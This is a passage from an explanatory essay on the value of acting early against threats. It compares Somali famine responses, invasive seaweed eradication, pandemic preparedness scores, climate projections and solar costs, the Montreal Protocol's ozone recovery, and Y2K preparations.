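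Somalia's population grew between the 2011 famine and 2022–24, so the contrast is larger when deaths are measured as a share of the population. The country had about 12 million people in 2013, so the famine's 258,000 deaths were around 2 percent of the population. The 71,100 deaths in 2022–24 were about 0.4 percent of almost 19 million. Even with the lowest estimate for the famine and the higher one for 2022–24, the famine killed about twice as large a share.

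Earlier aid probably accounts for some of this difference, but much else had changed. The famine came so soon after the drought of 2007–08 that many families had not rebuilt their herds or savings. In the Bay region, the price of red sorghum, a staple, more than tripled in the year to June 2011. Fighting and restrictions on aid agencies were worst in the southern areas where the crops failed, whereas in 2017–18 the deaths were spread more widely across the country. Good rains returned in the middle of 2018. But the later droughts also had added hardships, including large cholera and measles epidemics in 2017 and losses from COVID-19 before 2022.

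The death tolls are also uncertain. Ouchtar and colleagues' lower estimate for 2022–24 has a 95 percent interval of 28,200 to 125,100 deaths. The surveys appear to have missed densely populated parts of the south, probably because researchers could not get there safely. If more people died in those places, the improvement since 2011 is smaller than it looks.

The two later droughts are also a reason for caution in crediting the timing of aid. Newer estimates suggest that they killed similar numbers of people, although observers judged the response to the first much more favourably. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to rule out an effect of timing, and three droughts are too few to measure its size. The randomised trials of early cash isolate the effect of timing much better, but none tested it in a famine.

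### An invasive seaweed on two coasts

With an invasive species, delay matters for a simpler reason: the area to clear keeps growing. The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* is a popular aquarium plant, and an unusually hardy strain can smother native seagrass. In 1984 a diver saw a patch of about one square metre below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco, from which it had probably escaped. Scientists and officials argued for years over where it came from, whether it did harm and who should remove it. The seaweed covered about a hectare by 1989 and some 13,000 hectares of the Mediterranean seabed by the end of 2000, when there was no longer any hope of eradicating it.

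In June 2000 divers found the same strain in a lagoon north of San Diego, and soon afterwards in a harbour near Los Angeles. Treatment began 17 days after the discovery, according to *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (Anderson 2005). Divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and pumped chlorine underneath. California declared the seaweed eradicated in 2006, at a cost of more than $7 million.

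Speed was clearly important, but the Californians also had an easier task. Their seaweed was in sheltered, nearly enclosed water, where divers could search the whole bottom, while the Mediterranean patch was on an open coast, where boats carried fragments from port to port. The United States had also banned the strain in 1999 because of what had happened in the Mediterranean, so officials in San Diego did not have to argue about whether it was dangerous. They acted before any serious harm in California, but they had evidence of harm from Europe, which they would not have had if the threat had appeared everywhere at once.

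The benefit of eradication is also less certain than it seemed in 2000. The seaweed has since died back along much of the French and Italian coast, and biologists don't fully understand why. California may therefore have avoided a few decades of damage rather than permanent damage.

Larger samples support starting while an invasion is small. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002), in *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?*, examined 53 weed infestations that Californian officials had tried to eradicate. The officials usually succeeded with infestations smaller than one hectare. They eradicated about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000, while larger ones were very unlikely to be eradicated with realistic budgets. Some infestations are small because the species spreads slowly, rather than because people caught them early, and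 these species are easier to kill anyway. Most introduced species also never become serious pests, so some of the quick successes must have removed plants that would have done little harm.

Governments spend little on prevention, the stage at which money would achieve the most. Cuthbert and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, added up the recorded costs of invasive species since 1960. Damage came to about $1,131 billion and management to $95 billion, of which less than $3 billion was spent on keeping species out. These totals don't show what the spending achieved or how much harm another dollar of prevention would have avoided, because damage appears in the records only when prevention has failed.

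### Pandemic preparedness scores and COVID-19

Experts had graded countries' preparations just before the COVID-19 pandemic began, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare the grades with what happened. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their laboratories, disease surveillance, emergency plans, health systems and related capacities. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both had more deaths per person than many countries that scored far lower. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, closed its borders and had very few deaths.

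Early studies found that the scores predicted deaths poorly. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries' scores on this index and on a similar official evaluation with the deaths those countries had reported by July 2020. Neither score predicted lower mortality, but a larger share of people aged 65 or over strongly predicted higher mortality. In *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) analysed data from 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated the true number of infections instead of relying on reported cases, and adjusted for age and income. They still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Greater trust in other people and in government was associated with fewer infections.

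Simple comparisons are unfair to well-prepared countries for two reasons. First, countries with high scores tend to be rich and therefore old, and COVID-19 kills mainly the old. If 20 percent of one country's people are over 65 and only 4 percent of another's, the first country could have several times as many deaths per person with the same rate of infection. Second, a country with few laboratories misses many of its COVID-19 deaths, so poor preparation can make its record look better.

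Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of all deaths above normal, and compared each country's deaths with those expected given the age of its population. With these changes, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. The United States remained an exception, with far more deaths than its score suggested.

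This is better evidence than the early correlations, but it doesn't settle the matter. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, although anyone can check their data. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so their figures come from statistical models. If a model uses the quality of health care to estimate the missing deaths, part of the result may come from the model's own assumptions. Wealth is a harder problem, because rich countries score higher and also have better hospitals, more people who can work from home and earlier access to vaccines. Without adjusting for income, researchers may credit preparedness with the effects of wealth, but adjusting may remove some of the benefit of preparations that only rich countries could afford.

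The scores also measure a country's capacity to respond, but deaths depend on how and when it used that capacity. A government may have excellent laboratories but wait weeks to use them, or plan carefully for the wrong disease. New Zealand's result owed much to closing its border, which is easier for a remote island than for a country with long land borders.

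## Climate policy since the first warnings

Governments have had about 60 years to respond to climate change since the first official warnings, compared with a few weeks for COVID-19. Sixty years is long enough to check whether the warnings were right and what acting or waiting achieved.

### What scientists knew and when

The President's Science Advisory Committee gave an early official warning in an appendix to *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), its pollution report for US President Lyndon Johnson. The oceanographer Roger Revelle and four colleagues wrote the appendix using new measurements from Hawaii and the South Pole, where carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36 percent in five years. About half of the carbon dioxide people emitted by burning fuel was staying in the air.

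Revelle's group expected the carbon dioxide level in the air to be about 25 percent higher in 2000 than in the 19th century. The actual rise was about 30 percent. They calculated that a 25 percent rise could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C, but thought the method probably overestimated the effect. Temperature records did not support the warming estimate. The world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, although more than 40 percent of the extra carbon dioxide from fuel had entered the air in those years. They concluded that natural variation had hidden at least part of any warming.

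"Restoring the Quality of Our Environment", a 1965 White House report, recommended more measurements, better models and research on ways to cool the planet, such as floating reflective particles on the ocean. It did not discuss burning less fuel. The research it recommended was still useful early action, because later forecasts depended on it.

In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences to check predictions that carbon dioxide would warm the climate. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, at 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They looked for overlooked processes that could make the warming negligible and found none.

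In 2021 the IPCC gave the same central estimate of climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, roughly half as wide as the range four decades earlier. Governments that waited for scientists to settle the question before making decisions therefore gained little from the delay, at least on climate sensitivity.

Charney's group also thought the oceans could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might not notice it until a substantial change was inevitable. In a foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

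The timing and regional effects of warming were much less certain. Carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fuel use grew by 4 percent a year, but not until well into the 22nd century if fuel use stayed constant. The group also could not predict how the climate of any particular region would change, so a government could learn that the world would warm but not how warming would affect its own farms and coasts.

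In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the warming was not a chance fluctuation. Governments set up the IPCC the same year. In the 1992 climate convention, they adopted a version of the precautionary principle, and rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, though the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target.

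### How accurate the projections were

A fair test of the warnings has to include the ones that failed. For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for every early paper that gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared the resulting 17 projections, made from 1970 to 2001, with the warming that followed, up to 2017.

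A projection counted as consistent with observations if the difference between the two was within the statistical margin of error. Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

A projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong or because its user misjudged future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and his co-authors also compared projected and observed warming per unit of *radiative forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollutants. With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

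They also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a model projected 0.26°C, the score is about 0.7. The average was 0.69, so a typical projection missed the actual trend by nearly a third. Projections with that much error were accurate enough to show that serious warming was coming, but not precise enough to plan the height of a sea wall.

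A forecast can turn out too high partly because people acted. The scenario that Hansen called the most plausible in 1988 projected about 54 percent too much warming, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Governments had begun to restrict those chemicals in 1987.

In a critical reading of the study, McKitrick (2020) divides a projection into the climate's sensitivity and the expected increase in forcing, and notes that the second comes from economic forecasts outside the climate model. Correcting for errors in the expected forcing is the right way to test the physics, but a government planning for 2050 needs both parts to be right. Most of the early modellers overestimated future carbon dioxide. Several models from the 1970s also got temperatures about right because two errors cancelled out.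 They ignored the time the oceans take to heat up, which made the air warm too quickly, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

### What ExxonMobil forecast and what it told the public

Oil company scientists were making similar forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from other researchers.

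| Measure | Published projections (Hausfather and colleagues) | ExxonMobil projections (Supran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observed warming | 10 of 17 | 10 of 16 (63%), or 10 of 12 (83%) counting each graph or table once |
| Consistent after correcting for forcing | 14 of 17 | 12 of 16, or 9 of 12 |
| Average skill score | 0.69 | 0.67, or 0.72 for the company's own models |
| Average skill score after correcting for forcing | 0.69 | 0.67, or 0.75 for the company's own models |

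News coverage often reduced these results to the claim that the company's forecasts were "63 to 83 percent accurate". Those percentages are the share of projections that passed the consistency test, counted in two ways. Projections with wide error bars pass the test more easily. A 1982 projection, which the company marked as proprietary and circulated among its managers, had a skill score of 0.82 but narrowly failed the test, partly because it had no error bars. The earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming so much that a forecast of no change would have done better.

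The company's leaders publicly stressed doubt. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not yet have "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". By then the company's scientists had been circulating largely accurate predictions for nearly two decades. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about "what the principal drivers of climate change are".

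Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against the company, which denies misleading the public. This conflict of interest matters more for their choice of public statements than for the accuracy figures, which anyone can check by comparing the old graphs with the temperature record. Some uncertainty was also real, since the range for climate sensitivity was as wide in 2000 as in 1979, but it concerned whether warming would be moderate or severe rather than whether fossil fuels cause it.

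Governments could learn the facts without seeing the company's internal documents. Five of the 12 company documents with projections were published scientific papers, and the internal forecasts were no better than those of academics. If the company caused delay, it did so mainly by casting doubt on published science, much as tobacco companies had done. Supran and his co-authors did not estimate how much sooner governments would have acted without that campaign.

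### How solar power became cheap

While governments delayed general cuts in emissions, a few paid to develop alternatives to fossil fuels. The United States and Japan began large research programmes on solar power after the oil crisis of 1973, mostly to reduce their dependence on imported fuel. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. From 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, which cost German consumers tens of billions of euros. Chinese companies, with support from their government, built huge factories to supply this market and later a larger one at home.

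Solar panels cost more than $100 a watt in the mid-1970s, adjusted for inflation, and less than 50 cents by 2020. This fall made cutting emissions much cheaper. How strongly it supports the case for waiting depends on how much of it would have happened without the early buyers.

The price record alone can't show whether solar panels got cheaper because more of them were made or would have got cheaper anyway. If the cost falls by 20 percent each time the number of panels doubles, and the number doubles every two and a half years, the cost falls by about 8.5 percent a year. A graph of cost over time would show the same smooth decline if the panels had got cheaper by themselves. Lower prices also lead people to buy more panels, so cause and effect run in both directions.

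Engineers can learn more about why solar panels became cheaper by examining what changed each factor that affects their cost, such as the amount of silicon in a panel, its efficiency and the size of the factory. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this in 2018 for the years 1980 to 2012, when the cost fell by about 97 percent. They attributed roughly 60 percent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. These policies worked mainly by giving companies a reason to do their own research and build bigger factories. Publicly funded research was also important, especially before 2001.

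Taken literally, this means that without the market policies, panels in 2012 would have cost around 60 percent of their 1980 price instead of 3 percent. The true figure could be quite different, because the causes depend on one another. For example, a more efficient panel is worth more to a company that makes a million of them. Solar companies also benefited from silicon technology that the computer industry had developed. But even if market policies caused only half as much of the price decline as Kavlak and her co-authors estimated, panels in 2012 would have been about ten times as expensive without them.

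A country that bought no solar panels until 2020 therefore saved money by waiting, because Japan, Germany and others had bought them earlier. As de Groot pointed out, not every country can wait for others to buy first.

Solar power is also the winner among many technologies that governments supported, so any estimate of the return on early energy research has to include failures such as synthetic fuels and fast breeder reactors. Solar panels were well suited to early government support because factories make them in large numbers and can improve the design every few months, which nobody can do with a nuclear power station.

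### How much faster emissions now have to fall

Cheap solar panels reduce the cost of cutting each ton of emissions, but because of delay, emissions must now fall faster. A *carbon budget* is the total carbon dioxide people can emit while staying below a temperature limit. As in the earlier calculation of peak warming, the necessary yearly fall equals yearly emissions when cuts begin divided by the remaining budget.

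The calculation below uses the same budget for 2°C as before, a trillion tons of carbon since industrialisation began, or about 3,670 billion tons of carbon dioxide. For 1.5°C it uses about 2,890 billion tons of carbon dioxide, which the IPCC's 2021 assessment associated with an even chance of staying below the limit. People had emitted about 1,640 billion tons by the start of 2000, 1,980 billion by 2010 and 2,640 billion by 2026.

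| Cuts start in | Yearly emissions then (billion tons) | Left for 2°C (billion tons) | Yearly fall needed for 2°C | Left for 1.5°C (billion tons) | Yearly fall needed for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 31 | 2,030 | 1.5% | 1,250 | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 37 | 1,690 | 2.2% | 910 | 4.1% |
| 2026 | 42 | 1,030 | 4.1% | 250 | 17% |

Emissions fell by roughly 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. If cuts began in 2026, people would have to reduce emissions by almost that much every year, without such closures, to keep warming below 2°C. Keeping it below 1.5°C would require annual cuts more than three times as large.

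Errors in estimating the remaining carbon budget matter more as it runs out. If the budget were 100 billion tons smaller, the yearly cut in emissions needed from 2026 would rise from 4.1 to 4.5 percent to limit warming to 2°C, but from 17 to 28 percent for 1.5°C. These figures count only carbon dioxide and assume that nobody removes it from the air later.

Emissions have grown more slowly since 2010, so they do not have to fall as fast to limit warming to 2°C. If they had kept growing by almost 2 percent a year, they would have to fall by about 5 percent a year from 2026. Climate policy contributed to the slowdown, as did slower economic growth and the switch from coal to cheap gas in the United States.

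The table doesn't show what the cuts would have cost. A government that started cutting in 2000 would have had to buy expensive solar panels or rely more on nuclear power and efficiency. One that starts now can buy cheap panels and batteries but must replace equipment faster. Some of the coal burned since 2000 powered growth that lifted hundreds of millions of people in China and India out of poverty. Earlier cuts there could have slowed that growth, so delay had a real benefit. This argument is much weaker for rich countries, which could have cut first and bought more of the early panels.

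### The position in late 2026

The *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a yearly assessment by the United Nations Environment Programme, puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tons, counting other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The total is 0.1 billion tons lower than in 2024, far less than the margin of error of 5.5 billion. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but a drop in emissions from land, partly because of fewer wildfires, offset the increase. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tons, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

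UNEP has concluded that any path to limiting warming to 1.5°C now involves temporarily exceeding that level by more than 0.1°C. Warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Warming is already close to 1.5°C. In May, the World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75 percent chance that the average for 2026 to 2030 would exceed that level, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre.

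In the most ambitious path that UNEP still considers possible, total greenhouse gas emissions fall by 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, and warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C. The earlier benchmark, which started in 2019, required cuts of 5.0 percent a year and would have limited warming to no more than 0.1°C above 1.5°C. The latest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, compared with the 45 percent that the later path requires.

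Another five years of emissions at current levels would add about 200 billion tons of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Each year of delay now has about half the effect it had when emissions were growing by almost 2 percent a year, because emissions no longer rise much before cuts begin.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air could lower temperatures again after the peak. UNEP's most ambitious path requires removing about 320 billion tons this century, equal to nearly eight years of current emissions. If 200 billion tons cause 0.1°C of warming, removing 320 billion would reverse only about 0.16°C. According to Common Dreams' account of a separate UNEP report on carbon removal, even optimistic growth in removal is unlikely to lower temperatures by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. Most of the warming from past delay is therefore irreversible within the lifetimes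 of people alive today.

Policy has also moved backwards in places. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and in 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power that it had extended three years earlier. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C of progress, Health Policy Watch reports. Projections based on pledges rose from between 2.3 and 2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. A plan that spreads cuts over decades depends on later governments keeping to it, the weakness Tol identified in the economists' cheapest paths.

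Adaptation, which reduces the harm from warming that people can no longer prevent, is further behind. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023, they received $26 billion in public money from abroad for this.

### An unusually predictable threat

The climate warnings were sound, early spending on solar power paid off, and the world missed its chance of staying below 1.5°C because of general delay. But scientists studying climate change had advantages that they lack with most new dangers. They had known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they could measure the gas precisely anywhere on Earth. Eventual warming also turned out to be almost proportional to the total amount people had emitted. When a model's projection was wrong, scientists could usually find out whether the physics or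 the emissions forecast was at fault.

Forecasts that depended on what people would do were much less accurate. Early modellers overestimated future carbon dioxide, and since 2015 companies and households have installed solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasters expected. The record supports trusting a warning that rests on a tested mechanism and repeated measurements, but gives less reason to trust one about a danger whose course depends mainly on what people will invent and how others will use it.

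## The ozone layer and the year 2000 computer problem

Scientists who studied the ozone layer, like those who studied carbon dioxide, could measure the gases involved and test the chemistry in a laboratory. But governments acted much faster on ozone, agreeing on binding cuts 13 years after the first scientific warning.

Ozone is a form of oxygen found mostly in the stratosphere, a layer of the atmosphere that begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up. There it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. They don't burn, aren't very toxic, and react with almost nothing near the ground. That stability made them useful, but it also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.

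There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy more. One atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound. Over Antarctica the loss is much worse, because clouds form in the very cold winter stratosphere and reactions on their particles turn the stable compounds back into reactive chlorine. When sunlight returns in spring, most of the ozone at some heights disappears within weeks.

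CFCs also stay in the air for a long time, on average about 50 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12. Fifty years after the last release, 37 percent of the CFC-11 and 61 percent of the CFC-12 would remain. The gases build up like water in the bath described earlier. In the mid-1980s the amount of CFC-12 in the air was growing by about 4 percent a year, while natural processes removed about 1 percent a year. Emissions were therefore roughly five times removal, and they would have had to fall by 80 percent just to stop the level from rising.

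### From the first warning to the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs would destroy ozone, before anyone had observed any loss. Americans began to buy fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production of CFCs fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew.

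The scientific case for cutting emissions seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this ozone hole. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries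 to 1996.

Whether this was early depends on what counts as the harm. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, asked when scientists could first have detected the damage if today's satellites had been operating since 1950. They ran a climate model 16 times with slightly different starting conditions to separate the effect of chemicals from natural variation. The loss was detectable in the upper stratosphere above the tropics by 1957. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in use decades before CFCs became common. The loss over Antarctica became detectable in 1976, about a decade before anyone reported it.

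By that measure the treaty came 30 years after the damage began. But the total ozone overhead, which determines how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground, had not changed detectably by 1960. Skin cancer also takes decades to develop, so few people, if any, had fallen ill from ozone loss by 1987.

Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Some blamed air movements or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, researchers sent aircraft from Chile into the hole and found that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (ClO in the equations above) was highest. They announced this two weeks after the signing. The protocol was early action in the sense used here because the damage was visible but its cause was not yet widely accepted. The 1990 decision to end production came after scientists had settled the cause, but before most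 of the expected illness.

### Why governments agreed

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the ozone hole played no part in the talks because nobody could yet explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts this and argues that the hole changed how people thought about the risk, even though delegates kept it off the agenda. The dates fit both accounts, since governments had begun negotiating about CFCs before the discovery but agreed to cuts only after it.

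Governments took only limited action before the ozone hole was discovered. In the 1970s they restricted CFCs in spray cans, for which cheap alternative propellants already existed, and left most other uses alone. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began research on substitutes after 1974, largely stopped around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and started again in 1986. Substitutes helped governments to agree, but companies developed them partly because of the prospect of regulation.

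It also helped that fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs. They could sell the replacements, often at higher prices, so a ban threatened them less than a ban on coal threatens a coal company. DuPont supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to deter free riders. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products that contained them, from countries that stayed out. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose customers and suppliers as more countries joined.

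The United States expected to gain from the cuts even if no other country joined. In the late 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits, mostly avoided cancer deaths, of more than $3.5 trillion if other countries joined and $1.3 trillion if the United States acted alone. These benefits extend far into the next century and depend on the value placed on a life, but acting alone would still have paid even if the estimate were 50 times too high. No large country has faced such a favourable calculation in climate negotiations.

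The ozone hole probably explains why the later cuts were so fast and strict better than it explains why governments could agree at all. Without it, they might have continued for some years with partial measures like those of 1978. But even with a visible hole, governments might only have made promises if there had been no substitutes or trade rules.

### The world without the treaty

Several groups have simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated these chemicals. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production would grow by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years. In their model, the world loses 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics hardly changes until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing by 2058 as the cooling air begins to support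 the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than double in the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

Pindyck's model of waiting leaves out jumps like the sudden ozone loss in the 2050s. For more than 70 years, people who monitored only tropical ozone would have seen little reason for alarm, and by then the air would have contained enough chlorine to last for generations.

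Later simulations included other effects. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues calculated in 2013 that the treaty would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. Paul Young and colleagues reported in 2021 that, without the treaty, extra ultraviolet light would have damaged plants so badly that they absorbed much less carbon dioxide, which alone would have added 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the end of the century.

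The chemistry in these models is well tested, but their assumptions about human behaviour are unrealistic. Even without the Montreal Protocol, governments would hardly have let CFC production grow for 70 years while people got sunburned within minutes outdoors. The simulations show the harm from unlimited production, which is greater than the harm the treaty prevented.

Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues modelled the ozone layer up to 2013, using the actual weather and the chemical levels they would have expected without the Montreal Protocol. In their model, the Antarctic hole was 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole opened over the Arctic in 2011. The realistic alternative to early action may have been a treaty ten years later, rather than no treaty. If CFC-12 had kept growing by 4 percent a year for that decade, its concentration in the air would have risen by almost half, and about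 61 percent of the increase would have remained 50 years later.

### Recovery so far

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's article *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

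The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of recovery. WMO (2026) reports that the ozone deficit at the hole's deepest in 2025 was more than 25 percent smaller than the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes that size to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept the air over Antarctica cold. It says the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

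Natural variation, including weather, can enlarge or shrink an ozone hole, so Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues looked for a pattern of recovery that it was unlikely to produce by chance. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, they used models to work out the months and heights at which Antarctic ozone should increase as chlorine declines, then compared this pattern with satellite measurements since 2005. The measurements matched, and the researchers were 95 percent confident that the decline in ozone-depleting chemicals was causing the recovery. This is unusually direct evidence that a preventive policy worked, because it links the recovery to the chemicals the policy restricted.

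Elsewhere the recovery is slower and harder to see. In 2017–2020, ozone outside the polar regions was still 2 percent below its average for 1964–1980 and was rising by about 0.3 percent a decade. Guan and colleagues find a clear recovery in the upper stratosphere but no statistically significant one in the lower stratosphere worldwide. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) introduces the next assessment, whose full report is due at the end of this year.

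Some of the remaining delay comes from an exemption that seemed harmless in the 1990s. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because experts expected only 0.5 percent to leak and the use to decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate typical leakage at 3.6 percent and report that use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. They calculate that if this leakage continues, chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066.

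New sources of damage can also appear. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025) projects that ambitious growth in launches would reduce ozone by 0.29 percent, about as much as the layer now regains in a decade. Governments can correct such problems if they notice them. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising despite the ban. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and it reversed within a few years. The monitoring network that detected the rise has gaps, and at their November 2026 meeting the treaty's members failed to agree on how to run new stations.

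### A deadline in the calendar

The year 2000 problem, often called Y2K, also had a well-understood mechanism, but the evidence from it is much harder to interpret. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. A program that calculates the age of someone born in 1965 subtracts 65 from 99 in 1999 and gets 34. In 2000 it subtracts 65 from 00 and gets −65. Depending on how it uses the result, the program may stop, reject a valid payment or produce a wrong answer that nobody notices.

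Some faults appeared years before 2000. In 1992 a Minnesota school district invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to start kindergarten because its computer had read her birth year, 88, as 1988. Banks encountered the problem when they wrote loans that ran past 1999.

Programmers could repair a system by expanding every year to four digits or by windowing, in which a program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper because it took less work, but it only postponed the fault. Each repair was usually simple. The expense came from finding the dates among millions of lines of old code, often without the people who had written it, and then testing every system that exchanged data with the repaired one.

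The research company IDC estimated that the world spent $308 billion preparing computers for the year 2000, $134 billion of it in the United States. Companies spent some of that money on new computers they would soon have bought anyway.

On 1 January 2000, electricity, telephones and banks kept working almost everywhere. American intelligence officers lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours because a computer on the ground failed. Equipment that monitored radiation stopped working at a Japanese nuclear power station, without danger to the public. A few days earlier, thousands of British card machines had rejected payments because their software checked dates in the new year.

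The most serious known harm came to light months later. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and therefore their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women were wrongly told they were at low risk, and four of them were carrying affected babies.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax, while programmers replied that nothing went wrong because they had fixed it. This is the prevention paradox again, but preparations varied greatly in this case, which makes a comparison possible.

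*The Y2K Scare* (2005), by the Australian economist John Quiggin, compared countries that had prepared to different degrees and concluded that most of the spending had been unproductive or misdirected. Italy, South Korea and Russia had done far less than the United States, Britain or Australia but had hardly more trouble. Some Western governments had been worried enough about Russia to let embassy staff leave before the new year.

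The same was true within countries. In September 1999 only 28 percent of American schools had their most important systems ready, and about 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing to prepare. On the first working day of 2000, the government's Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. Analysts had expected about a quarter of the faults to appear before 2000, for example when organisations began financial years that ended in 2000. Few serious faults appeared early, even in places that had not prepared.

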